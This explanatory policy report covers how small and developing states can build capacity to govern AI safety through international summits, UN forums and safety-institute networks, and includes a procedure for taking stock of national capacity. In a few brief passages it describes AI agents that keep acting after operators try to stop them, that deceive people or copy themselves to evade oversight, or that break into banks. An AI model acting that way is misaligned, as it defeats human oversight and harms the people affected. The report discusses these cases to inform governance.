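# Building countries' capacity to govern AI safety through international multistakeholder forums

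## Background: AI safety, governance capacity and the forums that deal with them

Most countries do not build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but their banks, hospitals and ministries use it, usually through models that foreign companies develop and run. These countries therefore bear part of the risk when a model fails or someone misuses it. International forums on AI safety bring together governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups to help such countries understand and act on these risks.

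Barbados, a Caribbean state of fewer than 300,000 people, is one example. On 23 November 2026 it co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the United Nations. There, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, answered two questions about what should happen if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) broke into a Barbadian bank. One was whether the company behind the agent should have to pay, and the other was whether Barbados should be able to block that company's models with a "kill switch". She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and added that the power to end the service had to be "a condition of the sale".

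In the bank example, someone in Barbados would first have to notice the intrusion and work out that an AI agent had carried it out. The government could then order local firms to stop using the developer's models, but that would not stop an agent that an attacker was running from another country. A hospital that had built its records system around the same model would also need a backup. Investigators would probably need logs that only the developer holds to reconstruct what the agent did. Victims could get compensation only if a law made the developer liable and the developer had some reason to obey the court's judgment. Another country might have encountered the same fault a month earlier, but Barbados would know about it only if somebody had reported it.

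In 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. In a preliminary report released in July 2026, the panel found that many developing countries often depend on technologies they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. The United States has around three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent, according to UN News' *AI explained*.

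### The basic terms

**AI safety** means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank is misusing it. A hospital system that recommends the wrong dose because it handles the patient's language badly has malfunctioned. Loss of control would include an agent that keeps acting after its operators have tried to stop it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, has warned of both misuse and loss of control. He said that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

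The categories overlap in practice. In some languages with little digital text, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's work from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN). This malfunction makes misuse easier, and it most affects countries whose languages the developers tested least.

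This definition doesn't cover everything people worry about. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also count bias, privacy, energy use, intellectual property and effects on jobs among the risks that AI governance has to address. People disagree about how much of that list belongs under "safety", and the agenda of the international AI summits has shifted with that disagreement.

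**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, though a ministry may still be using it.

**Governance** includes more than what governments do. The most widely used definition comes from a 2005 UN summit in Tunis, which defined internet governance as the work of governments, companies and civil society, each in its own role, in developing and applying shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The same definition works for AI. It covers a law on liability for AI agents, a technical standard for testing models, and a clause in a hospital's contract that requires the supplier to report faults within a day.

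**Governance capacity** is the people, law, money, technical means and institutions a country needs to judge AI risks, set rules, respond to incidents and negotiate. One countable example is a team that responds to computer security incidents. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The World Bank classes roughly three times as many economies as high-income as it does low-income, but that explains only a little of the eighty-fold gap. The income groups also do not show small states separately, and Barbados, for example, counts as high-income.

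An **AI safety institute**, a more specialised form of governance capacity, is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Some of these bodies now have other names, such as France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

**Development capacity** is the computing power, data, skills and capital a country needs to build or adopt AI. A country can develop this capacity without training a frontier model. The UN panel described three routes in a brief it published the day before the Bridgetown summit. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. An agriculture ministry might take the second route by renting computing power and using local data to adapt an open model that answers farmers' questions in their own language. All three routes depend on investment in data, suitable computing power, skills, working practices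 and institutions, and the panel found that investment was scarcest in data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

The two kinds of capacity overlap in part. The engineers who adapt a model for farmers could also test an imported one, and test questions written with native speakers would help with both tasks. But a country can have plenty of one kind and little of the other. For example, it may own a large data centre while no official has the legal power to demand an incident report, or it may have a competent regulator that sets conditions on imported systems but no data centre. Forums tend to discuss both kinds as "capacity-building", so it is useful to ask which kind an offer would supply. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools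 of processors, which would add mainly to development capacity. Mottley's argument there concerned governance capacity. She said that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Tan's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026).

### Who speaks, who drafts and who decides

In a **multilateral** process, only governments negotiate and adopt the text. Companies and campaigners may be allowed to speak or comment, but only on terms that governments set. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance this way, through a resolution that member states adopted by consensus in August 2025.

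A **multistakeholder forum** is a meeting or process in which governments, companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society all take part, with or without equal standing. The Internet Governance Forum, which the UN Secretary-General has convened every year since 2006, is the oldest of those that now deal with AI. Anyone may attend free of charge, and participants meet as equals. A 40-member advisory group from governments, companies, civil society and the academic and technical communities plans the programme, much of which consists of workshops that participants propose. A chair's summary and a set of "messages" record the discussion. The forum's purpose is to inform people who make decisions elsewhere, and participants do not vote on resolutions or sign treaties.

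Multistakeholder bodies can take decisions, and ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages the internet's domain names, does so routinely. Kerry and colleagues describe how its board, which once answered to a US government agency, now answers to the internet's stakeholders. They consider this evidence that self-organised international governance can last, but note that AI raises a much broader set of public policy questions and so needs more involvement from policymakers.

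Many of the forums that matter for AI safety combine governments with other stakeholders. For the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, the host government invited about 100 guests, including world leaders, academics and technology executives such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to Reuters. The executives attended, but the resulting declaration was signed by 28 countries, according to Nover's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul*. The Global Dialogue, which the UN launched in September 2025, has ambassadors as co-chairs but also gives other stakeholders a part. The launch programme allotted time for statements by states, UN bodies and other stakeholders, and assigned the closing summary to a speaker from a group called Youth for Privacy, according to the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025).

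Participants therefore argue over the label "multistakeholder". At the Dialogue's first full session, in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries. He asked for genuinely multistakeholder processes and said the UN should set an example in its own practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). An organisation deciding whether to attend a forum will learn more from the forum's rules of procedure than from the word in its title. It needs to know whether it can speak, whether it will see the draft before the meeting, and whether anyone needs its consent.

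This draft is usually the **outcome document**, the text a forum produces. It may be a call to action, a chair's summary that only the chair has to agree to, or a declaration that governments have negotiated line by line.

### The main forums

Each AI summit takes place in a different country. Britain held the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 to seek a shared understanding of AI's risks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). South Korea and Britain held a smaller, partly virtual meeting in Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted a summit in Paris in February 2025. India hosted one in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026, according to PTI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027, after a series of preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, under plans published in the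 Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

The UN's two standing forums have a wider membership. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, alongside companies, academics and civil society. The Internet Governance Forum became a permanent UN forum in December 2025, and more than 178 national, regional and youth forums have formed around it. It covers far more than AI, but the theme of its next meeting, according to its *IGF 2026*, is governing the internet "in the Age of Intelligence".

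The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the UK government, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after later talks in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. Its ten members are Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the European Union. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American or Caribbean country belongs. At its Seoul meeting in July 2026, the network presented its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators of AI models, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's institute, AISI.

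The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Forum | Convener | Dates | Who may attend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A different host government each time | First: Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023. Next: Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | The host's guests from governments, international organisations, companies, academia and civil society | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |
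| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | First: Geneva, 6–7 July 2026. Next: New York, 3–4 May 2027 | All UN member states, with companies, civil society, academia and technical bodies | United Nations |
| Internet Governance Forum | UN Secretary-General | Yearly since 2006. Next: Nairobi, 14–18 December 2026 | Anyone, free of charge, in person or online | Internet Governance Forum |
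| Network of AI safety institutes | Its ten members | Latest: Seoul, July 2026. Next: no date given | Member institutes; companies and civil society joined them in Seoul | AISI |
| Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety | Barbados and the United Nations | 23 November 2026. No repeat scheduled | More than 250 people came, from governments, companies, safety institutes, academia and civil society | Tan |

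### From a meeting to lower risk

Holding a meeting does not make a bank in Barbados any safer. If a forum helps, it does so through a chain of steps:

*forum → shared understanding → political interest at home → commitment → governance capacity → lower risk*

**Shared understanding** means that participants use the same terms, accept the same core evidence and know where they disagree, and that each knows the others do too. Suppose officials from twenty countries leave a meeting agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident. Back home, some of them persuade a minister, and bank customers or a doctors' association start asking what the government would do in an emergency. These questions are a form of **grass-roots political interest**, which is attention and organised demand from citizens and local groups that politicians have reason to answer. The government then commits to reporting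 incidents to the other nineteen countries. It hires and trains a response team and passes a law that gives the team access to developers' records. The next attack does less damage because the team already knows the pattern.

Any of these links can fail. The officials may agree on a definition and then move to other jobs. They may understand the risk well, but voters may not raise it. By Gill's count in Global Issues, 135 leaders mentioned concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, against three in 2017, but these speeches are poor evidence of public demand at home. Public interest may focus on another problem, such as job losses, and produce no commitment on safety. A government may never fund its pledge. New capacity may also fail to reduce the risk. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but hardly anyone has tested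 whether they work, according to the panel's findings in UN News.

If each of the five links held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). The 70 percent is invented, and real links are not independent, since a country with strong public interest is also more likely to fund its pledges. The steps can also come in a different order. For example, a scandal at home may prompt a minister to attend the forum.

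Evaluators distinguish three stages in a forum's effects. An **output** is something the forum itself produces, such as an outcome document or a training course. An **outcome** is something participants then do differently, such as passing the law on developers' records. **Impact** is the resulting change in the world, in this case fewer or less damaging incidents. Effects at each stage need to be compared with the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened without the forum. For example, Barbados might have set up its response team anyway after a serious incident at one of its banks.

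## Deciding whether to treat AI safety as a matter of governance

Before a government sends anyone to a forum on AI safety, it has to decide what kind of problem it wants help with. One common answer is "governance, not development", which is ambiguous because people in AI companies and people in aid agencies mean different things by "development".

### Two meanings of "governance, not development"

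In an AI company, development means training a model, testing it and building in safeguards. Someone there who favours governance argues that public rules should settle how safe a model has to be, rather than the company's engineers alone. In an aid agency or an economy ministry, development means building a country's capacity to make and use AI. Someone there who favours governance wants to spend the next million dollars on inspectors and incident teams before processors and start-up grants.

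An official can take one side in the first argument and the other side in the second. A finance minister may believe that developers should have strict legal duties and still spend the whole AI budget on a data centre. A central bank may train its own AI examiners but let developers design the safety tests, because it believes nobody else knows the models well enough.

The contrasts between governance and technical work, and between government and developer responsibility, are matters of emphasis. A law can oblige a developer to add a safeguard, but engineers still have to build it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments gave the developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but also agreed to develop their own public-sector capability. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari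 and Hickok, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where participants called safety a systemic governance challenge rather than a narrow technical one. Their idea of governance still included technical controls such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Governance is one side of both contrasts, so three columns are enough to compare what each choice changes.

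| | Leave safety to company engineers | Build capacity to govern AI | Build capacity to make and adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry in charge | None in particular; each ministry deals with its own suppliers | Digital, justice or interior ministry, with the bank and health regulators | Economy, industry or education ministry |
| What the budget buys | Subscriptions and support contracts | Testers, investigators, lawyers, an incident response team | Data centres, cloud credits, datasets, training courses |
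| Who attends a forum | Company safety teams and academic researchers | Regulators, legislators, safety institutes, consumer and patient groups | Investors, cloud and chip suppliers, start-ups, development banks |
| What counts as success | Models pass the developers' own tests | Officials find faults early, stop unsafe systems and get compensation for victims | More people and firms use AI, and local firms build more of it |

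The choice of ministry probably matters most, because it tends to determine the other choices. An economy ministry that has to report investment figures will send investment officials to a summit, and they will return with investment pledges.

### The case for governance

The usual case for public rules has three premises. The first is that AI risks cross borders. Governments at Bletchley called many of these risks "inherently international in nature". According to Global Issues, Gill, the UN envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". The premise clearly holds for an AI agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from a server abroad, but less so for a hospital system that misreads a patient's creole, which a national health regulator could deal with without an international summit. It supports international forums more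 strongly for misuse and loss of control than for malfunction. Even so, developers sell the same model in dozens of countries, and a hospital in one would want to know about a fault that a hospital in another had already found.

The second premise is that developers do not bear the full cost of the harm their models may do. In an example with invented figures, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm worldwide. A $300 million safeguard would halve that chance.

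- Expected harm without the safeguard: 1% × $100bn = $1bn
- Expected harm with the safeguard: 0.5% × $100bn = $500m
- Expected saving for the world: $500m
- Expected saving for a developer liable for 10% of the harm: $50m

If the developer pays for the safeguard, the world as a whole is $200 million better off but the developer is $250 million worse off, so a developer that looks only at its own costs will not pay.

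A legislature could change that decision by raising the developer's share of the liability above 60 percent, since 60 percent of $500 million is $300 million. But a developer with $5 billion in assets cannot pay out $100 billion, whatever a court orders, so even full liability would make the safeguard worth at most $25 million to that developer (0.5% × $5bn). A regulator could instead require the safeguard. A country that would suffer a thousandth of the harm would save only $500,000 in expected harm, so it would not fund the safeguard by itself either, which is an argument for countries to act together.

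The result also depends on the assumed 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were below 0.6 percent, a rule requiring the safeguard would cost more than it saved. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely, and the developer holds most of the relevant evidence.

Real developers pay for safety work that no court has ordered, partly because they would lose customers and staff after a bad accident. But competition discourages this spending. In the example, a rival that skipped the safeguard would have $300 million more to spend on computing power. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had this sort of pressure in mind when he warned in September 2026 against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

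The third premise is that buyers cannot inspect what they buy. The governments at Bletchley wrote that the capabilities behind the most serious risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", even by developers. A hospital buying a model knows far less than the developer, since it has seen neither the training data nor the internal test results. If every hospital tested the model separately, they would repeat the same expensive work, and most would do it badly. A public regulator checks medicines once on behalf of all patients, and the same reasoning favours a public body that tests models.

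Buyers can also ask for protection that works when inspection fails, such as Mottley's condition of sale, under which a government could cut off a model in an emergency. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, which sells an alternative to the American suppliers, used similar words for a different worry. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Mensch said every organisation that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier might withdraw the service at any moment. A contract or a law could meet Mottley's demand, but keeping a service running after a supplier withdraws it would probably require a second supplier, which involves a country's capacity to develop AI.

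Together these premises make a fairly strong case against leaving safety to company engineers. They bear much less on the second contrast, since a country with no AI industry might accept all of them and still think that processors and training courses should come first.

### Objections and replies

Some specialists argue that countries cannot effectively govern AI if they lack the capacity to build it. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that experts from Europe, Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean stressed this point at a series of workshops.

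A country can govern AI safety without being able to develop AI. Most countries have never built an airliner, yet their aviation authorities inspect airlines and can ground a plane. Gill distinguishes between countries' lack of the computing power and talent to develop AI and their lack of the means to test other people's models and prepare for incidents. Many countries have both gaps, but a government could close much of the gap in testing and preparation without developing AI itself.

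But aviation authorities in small countries rely heavily on certificates from the manufacturer's home country, and AI has no equally dependable equivalent. Participants at the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe pointed out that no independent international institution has the mandate or capacity to check whether countries and companies keep their safety commitments. Until one does, a small state needs some engineers who can examine a model themselves, and they will have much the same skills as engineers who build with AI. The objection is a good reason to hire such engineers, but it does not show that a country must first train its own model.

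For small states, gaining leverage over AI developers is harder than gaining the knowledge to regulate them. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a group of former presidents and prime ministers and several AI scientists, including Bengio, "reject claims that governments cannot or should not regulate AI". They call it misleading to say that the technology moves too fast or that companies will regulate themselves. Even if they are right, a developer could respond to a strict Barbadian law by leaving Barbados, at little cost to itself. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before they get access to markets, according to allAfrica. The European Union can credibly threaten to deny companies access to its market, but small states would probably have to make that threat as a region.

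A second group of critics worries that talk of safety delays access to AI in poor countries that need it. If a model would help nurses spot sepsis in a district with no doctor, more patients may die with each month spent reviewing it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, conceded at Bridgetown that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but said its spread in the global South needed to speed up. Microsoft sells AI services there, but that commercial interest doesn't make him wrong.

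There is little sign that safety rules have been the main obstacle to AI adoption so far. *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact the Role of International Cooperation* (2025), Digital Watch's summary of a June 2025 session, lists three primary barriers named by speakers from governments and international organisations: poor infrastructure, a shortage of skills and a lack of culturally relevant data. Safety rules are not among them. This is weak evidence about the future, since the experience of countries with few rules does not show what strict rules would do. The effect would depend largely on the rule. Requiring a supplier to report faults within a day does not delay adoption, but a licence for every medical model might take a year. Funding is a more immediate conflict, because money a ministry spends on inspectors is no longer available for processors.

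Mottley rejects the choice. According to Tan, she told the Bridgetown summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable. Xinhua reports that she also said there that all countries should be able to develop and test AI, and to use it as they see fit. The UN panel's work on languages gives her some support. Models can be less safe in languages with little digital text, so including their speakers in testing is itself a safety measure. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian innovation minister, warned in The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) that access would mean little to small states without the capacity to use and sustain the technology.

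Caribbean governments do not all share Mottley's sense of danger. In 2025 she said that without better education, stronger regional governance and safeguards for democracy, the region risked "being recolonised again". A minister in Trinidad and Tobago publicly disagreed (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *Minister rejects Barbados PM’s concerns about recolonisation through AI*, 2025). Mottley's position also leaves a practical problem unsolved. Safety and inclusion may be inseparable in principle, but a finance ministry still has to divide a budget between them, and a sponsor can fund only inclusion and call it safety.

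Other critics think the UN's forums already put too much emphasis on access to AI. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) object to the Dialogue's assumption that more access to AI is inherently desirable and that less access is a deficit to overcome. They point out that its list of themes placed AI opportunities and capacity gaps ahead of safety and human rights. In their view, this obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads and lets participants avoid asking whether AI works in development projects at all.

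The order of a list is weak evidence for a whole ideology. But whether AI works is a good question, and it directly affects the argument about delay. A slow review harms patients if the sepsis model saves lives. If the model performs no better than the nurses' existing checklist, the delay does patients no harm and may save the hospital money. A country can find out only by testing the model, which is a form of governance capacity.

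The objection I find hardest to set aside would be that only a few states and companies can make frontier models safer.

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, according to Nolan. Aneja and Gupta note that the United States also stayed out of the Global Dialogue or took little part in it. Participants at the February meeting concluded that meaningful global governance of AI safety requires all the major AI powers to take part.

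For some risks, other countries can still limit the damage a model does without changing the model, by keeping backup systems and training people to respond to incidents. They can also use their purchasing to press for safeguards. In the invented example, the developer would lose $250 million by adding the safeguard. Buyers whose contracts brought it more than $250 million in profit could change its decision by refusing to buy without the safeguard. Tewari and Hickok list purchasing requirements from large institutions among the ways to get safer practices before comprehensive regulation arrives.

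None of this does much to reduce the risk of losing control of the most advanced AI models. A response team in Bridgetown cannot stop a model that its developer in California has failed to stop. The critics are largely right about this risk, and a forum without the United States and China can do little more than put pressure on them.

People who accept the case for governance also disagree about which harms to govern. For many participants at the February meeting, particularly those from the global South, AI safety is primarily about harms that are already happening, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. They feared that too much attention to frontier risks would lead to the neglect of these harms. One of them called the dispute a "tyranny of small differences". The Elders also want AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. *Integrating Caribbean realities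 into global AI safety policies* (Ramlal, 2025) argues that global safety frameworks often overlook the needs of small regions and their languages. A wider definition gives more countries a reason to attend, but it also makes it easier for a host to fill an agenda without discussing catastrophic risk.

### How the summit agenda changed, 2023 to 2026

Britain convened the Bletchley summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the summit's declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and to develop policies on it in their own countries. Britain also launched an AI safety institute to give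 the public sector its own capability for safety testing, according to a statement on the UK Parliament website. This corresponds to the middle column of the table above.

In the declaration, the signatories also welcomed policies that could help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pairing of opportunity and risk across multilateral texts on AI, so we learn little from finding both in one declaration. The relative weight given to each is more informative, and it shifted over the next three summits.

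In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are interrelated goals". Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement. China attended but did not sign the leaders' declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* says the reason is unclear, but suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse what it saw as a Western-centred approach.

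The agenda had widened, but the safety passages became more specific. The ministers named models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to define the thresholds at which such risks would be severe and to prepare proposals before the next summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders also agreed to develop the network of safety institutes, and companies made their own safety pledges.

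The February 2025 Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Its first priority is "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities and in one short paragraph, where the signatories commend the earlier summits and promise more work on transparency and information integrity. China signed, as did some non-governmental bodies, including the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer organisation. The full text and list of signatories are in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

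Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States seems to have objected to governance itself, while Britain wanted the statement to cover governance and security more fully.

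In New Delhi a year later, all three countries endorsed the declaration. The official list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has 89 names, including the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia, 2026) gives a later total of 91. The declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". Its nearest equivalent is a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", in which the endorsers recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

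Safety did come up in New Delhi outside the declaration. AI companies committed to better testing in languages and cultures they had neglected, which would help with the failures that the UN panel described. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of it reached the official outcome. Some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. This was partly what India intended, and its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion in AI and related investment over the following two years.

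The record only partly supports the idea that safety disappeared because more countries joined. The Bletchley signatories already included China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and their declaration had the starkest language on catastrophic harm. Each host also chose its own themes, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. Britain endorsed the New Delhi text even though it is no firmer on global governance than the one Britain had refused, which suggests that governments consider their relations with the host as well as the wording.

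Governments remained interested in AI safety. According to Global Issues, by November 2026 Norway and Finland had gathered signatures from 32 states and the European Commission for a call to keep frontier models under control. The call was made outside the summit series, so anyone who followed only the summit declarations would have missed it.

### Two UN resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, addressed both kinds of capacity within four months. On 21 March 2024 it adopted a resolution drafted by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted one drafted by China on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Both resolutions passed by consensus, are non-binding and exclude military AI.

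The American text is closer to a governance agenda. It encourages states to develop regulatory and governance approaches, and calls on them to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. It also calls for help for developing countries so that they can share in AI's benefits. Two months later in Seoul, leaders said the text had "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards".

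China's resolution focuses mainly on development capacity. It calls for technical assistance, training, joint research and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The text names no country, but this provision clearly bears on US restrictions on advanced chip exports to China.

China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions. This was a limited diplomatic success, since a state could support both without spending anything or deciding which should come first. As a result, almost any programme activity now has a UN mandate. A ministry can cite the American resolution to justify a testing laboratory and the Chinese one to justify a course in using chatbots, and describe both as capacity-building.

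### Telling safety capacity from adoption

The Bridgetown summit's call to action has "AI Safety" in its title and asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua. A recipient could spend that money on either kind of capacity. Before joining or funding a programme with a similar name, it helps to ask the people who run it specific questions.

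- What will officials be able to refuse or stop afterwards that they cannot refuse or stop now? If nobody can name anything, the programme is probably about adoption.
- Which jobs will remain when the grant ends? A course that teaches 5,000 civil servants to use a chatbot produces 5,000 users. Two permanent posts for incident investigators would do more for safety, though they make a less impressive figure in an annual report.
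- Who may use the computing power, and for what? Engineers could run safety tests on a shared regional pool of processors. Unless the rules reserve time for testing, start-ups and ministries with applications to launch will probably fill the queue.
- Who chooses the tests, and may they publish a bad result? Testing in local languages can reveal where a model is unsafe, or it can simply help the developer to sell it in a new market. It can do both if the testers are free to report what they find.
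- Does the sponsor sell AI? A cloud company may pay for excellent training, but its staff will find it awkward to teach a ministry how to cancel a contract.
- Would the managers report a success if a ministry tested a system and decided not to buy it? For an adoption programme that is a lost user. In a programme that is really about safety, the managers should be able to put it in the annual report as a result.

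## Finding out what a country lacks and how to supply it

A government that knows what it lacks can ask a forum for something specific, such as places for two officials in another country's testing unit. Otherwise, it will probably accept whatever the sponsors offer.

International rankings can't replace a country's own stocktaking, because they mostly measure the capacity to develop AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The tiers depend on a country's computing power, data, skilled workers, international collaboration and digital economy, and on whether it has a national AI strategy. A country could do well on all six and still have nobody able to investigate an attack on a bank.

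### A procedure for taking stock

An audit office or a central bank is a better choice to run the stocktaking than the ministry in charge of AI alone, which would be assessing its own work. Auditors and central bank staff also already know how to request documents and when to doubt them.

1. Choose three incidents that could plausibly happen within a year. In Barbados they might be an AI agent that breaks into a bank, a hospital system that recommends wrong doses because it misreads the local creole, and a foreign supplier that withdraws its model overnight.
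2. Write down what officials would have to do in the first hour, the first week and the first year of each incident. Sort these tasks under six heads: legal powers, expert staff, model testing, incident response, procurement terms and diplomacy.
3. Find the person who would do each task and ask for proof that somebody has done it before, in a real case or a drill.
4. Score each head. Nothing at all scores 0, a document scores 1, one real case or drill scores 2, and regular practice scores 3.
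5. In each incident, find the earliest task that would fail, and start there.

Auditors who ask a ministry what institutions it has will get a list, but some of those institutions may exist only on paper. Asking about incidents makes this harder to hide. Auditors should also not average the scores, because a country with 3 for testing and 0 for legal powers can find a dangerous fault but has no legal power to act on it.

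The choice of incidents is partly political. A bank regulator and a nurses' union would choose different ones, so it is worth asking both. The Tech Policy Press critique *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* likewise calls the UN panel's questions about how states should build AI capacity "fundamentally political".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has an online AI Policy Toolkit, linked from its article *From dialogue to delivery*. A government can use it to map its existing policies and find examples from elsewhere. This is sensible preparation, but a policy by itself scores only 1.

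### Legal powers

A government lawyer should be able to name the section of the law that lets an official demand logs from a foreign AI supplier, suspend a system in a hospital, or fine a company that hides a fault. A case where an official used the power is better evidence, even if the target was an ordinary software company. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, argued in New Delhi in February 2026 that rules are not put into practice without an agency that can enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

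Most published figures cover national AI strategies because they are easier to count than enforcement cases. According to the United Nations, 59 percent of its member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, nor did 84 percent of the least developed countries. Many countries with a strategy lacked a clear plan for carrying it out. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports that under a third of developing countries had a strategy, citing the UN scientific panel's July 2026 report.

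These figures are a poor guide to a country's legal powers. A country with no AI strategy may have a banking law that already lets its central bank inspect any supplier's systems, and an impressive strategy does not guarantee such a law.

### Expert staff

Auditors should look at the payroll rather than the organisation chart. They need to know how many people are employed, how many of their salaries come from the ordinary budget, and what would happen if the best two resigned. If testing would stop without them, the score should be low, however good those two people are.

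The skills a country needs depend on the task. The UN panel wrote in July 2026 that most countries, including many rich ones, "lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable 'frontier' models" (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*). A small state doesn't have to close that gap alone, but it needs someone who can read a foreign institute's test report and work out whether the results apply to a local hospital. An engineer or statistician could probably learn to do that in months.

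### Model testing, including in local languages

The best evidence that a country can test AI systems is a test report that changed a decision, for example by leading a ministry to delay or refuse a purchase. If every report ends in approval, the systems may all have been good, or the testers may not have felt free to fail one.

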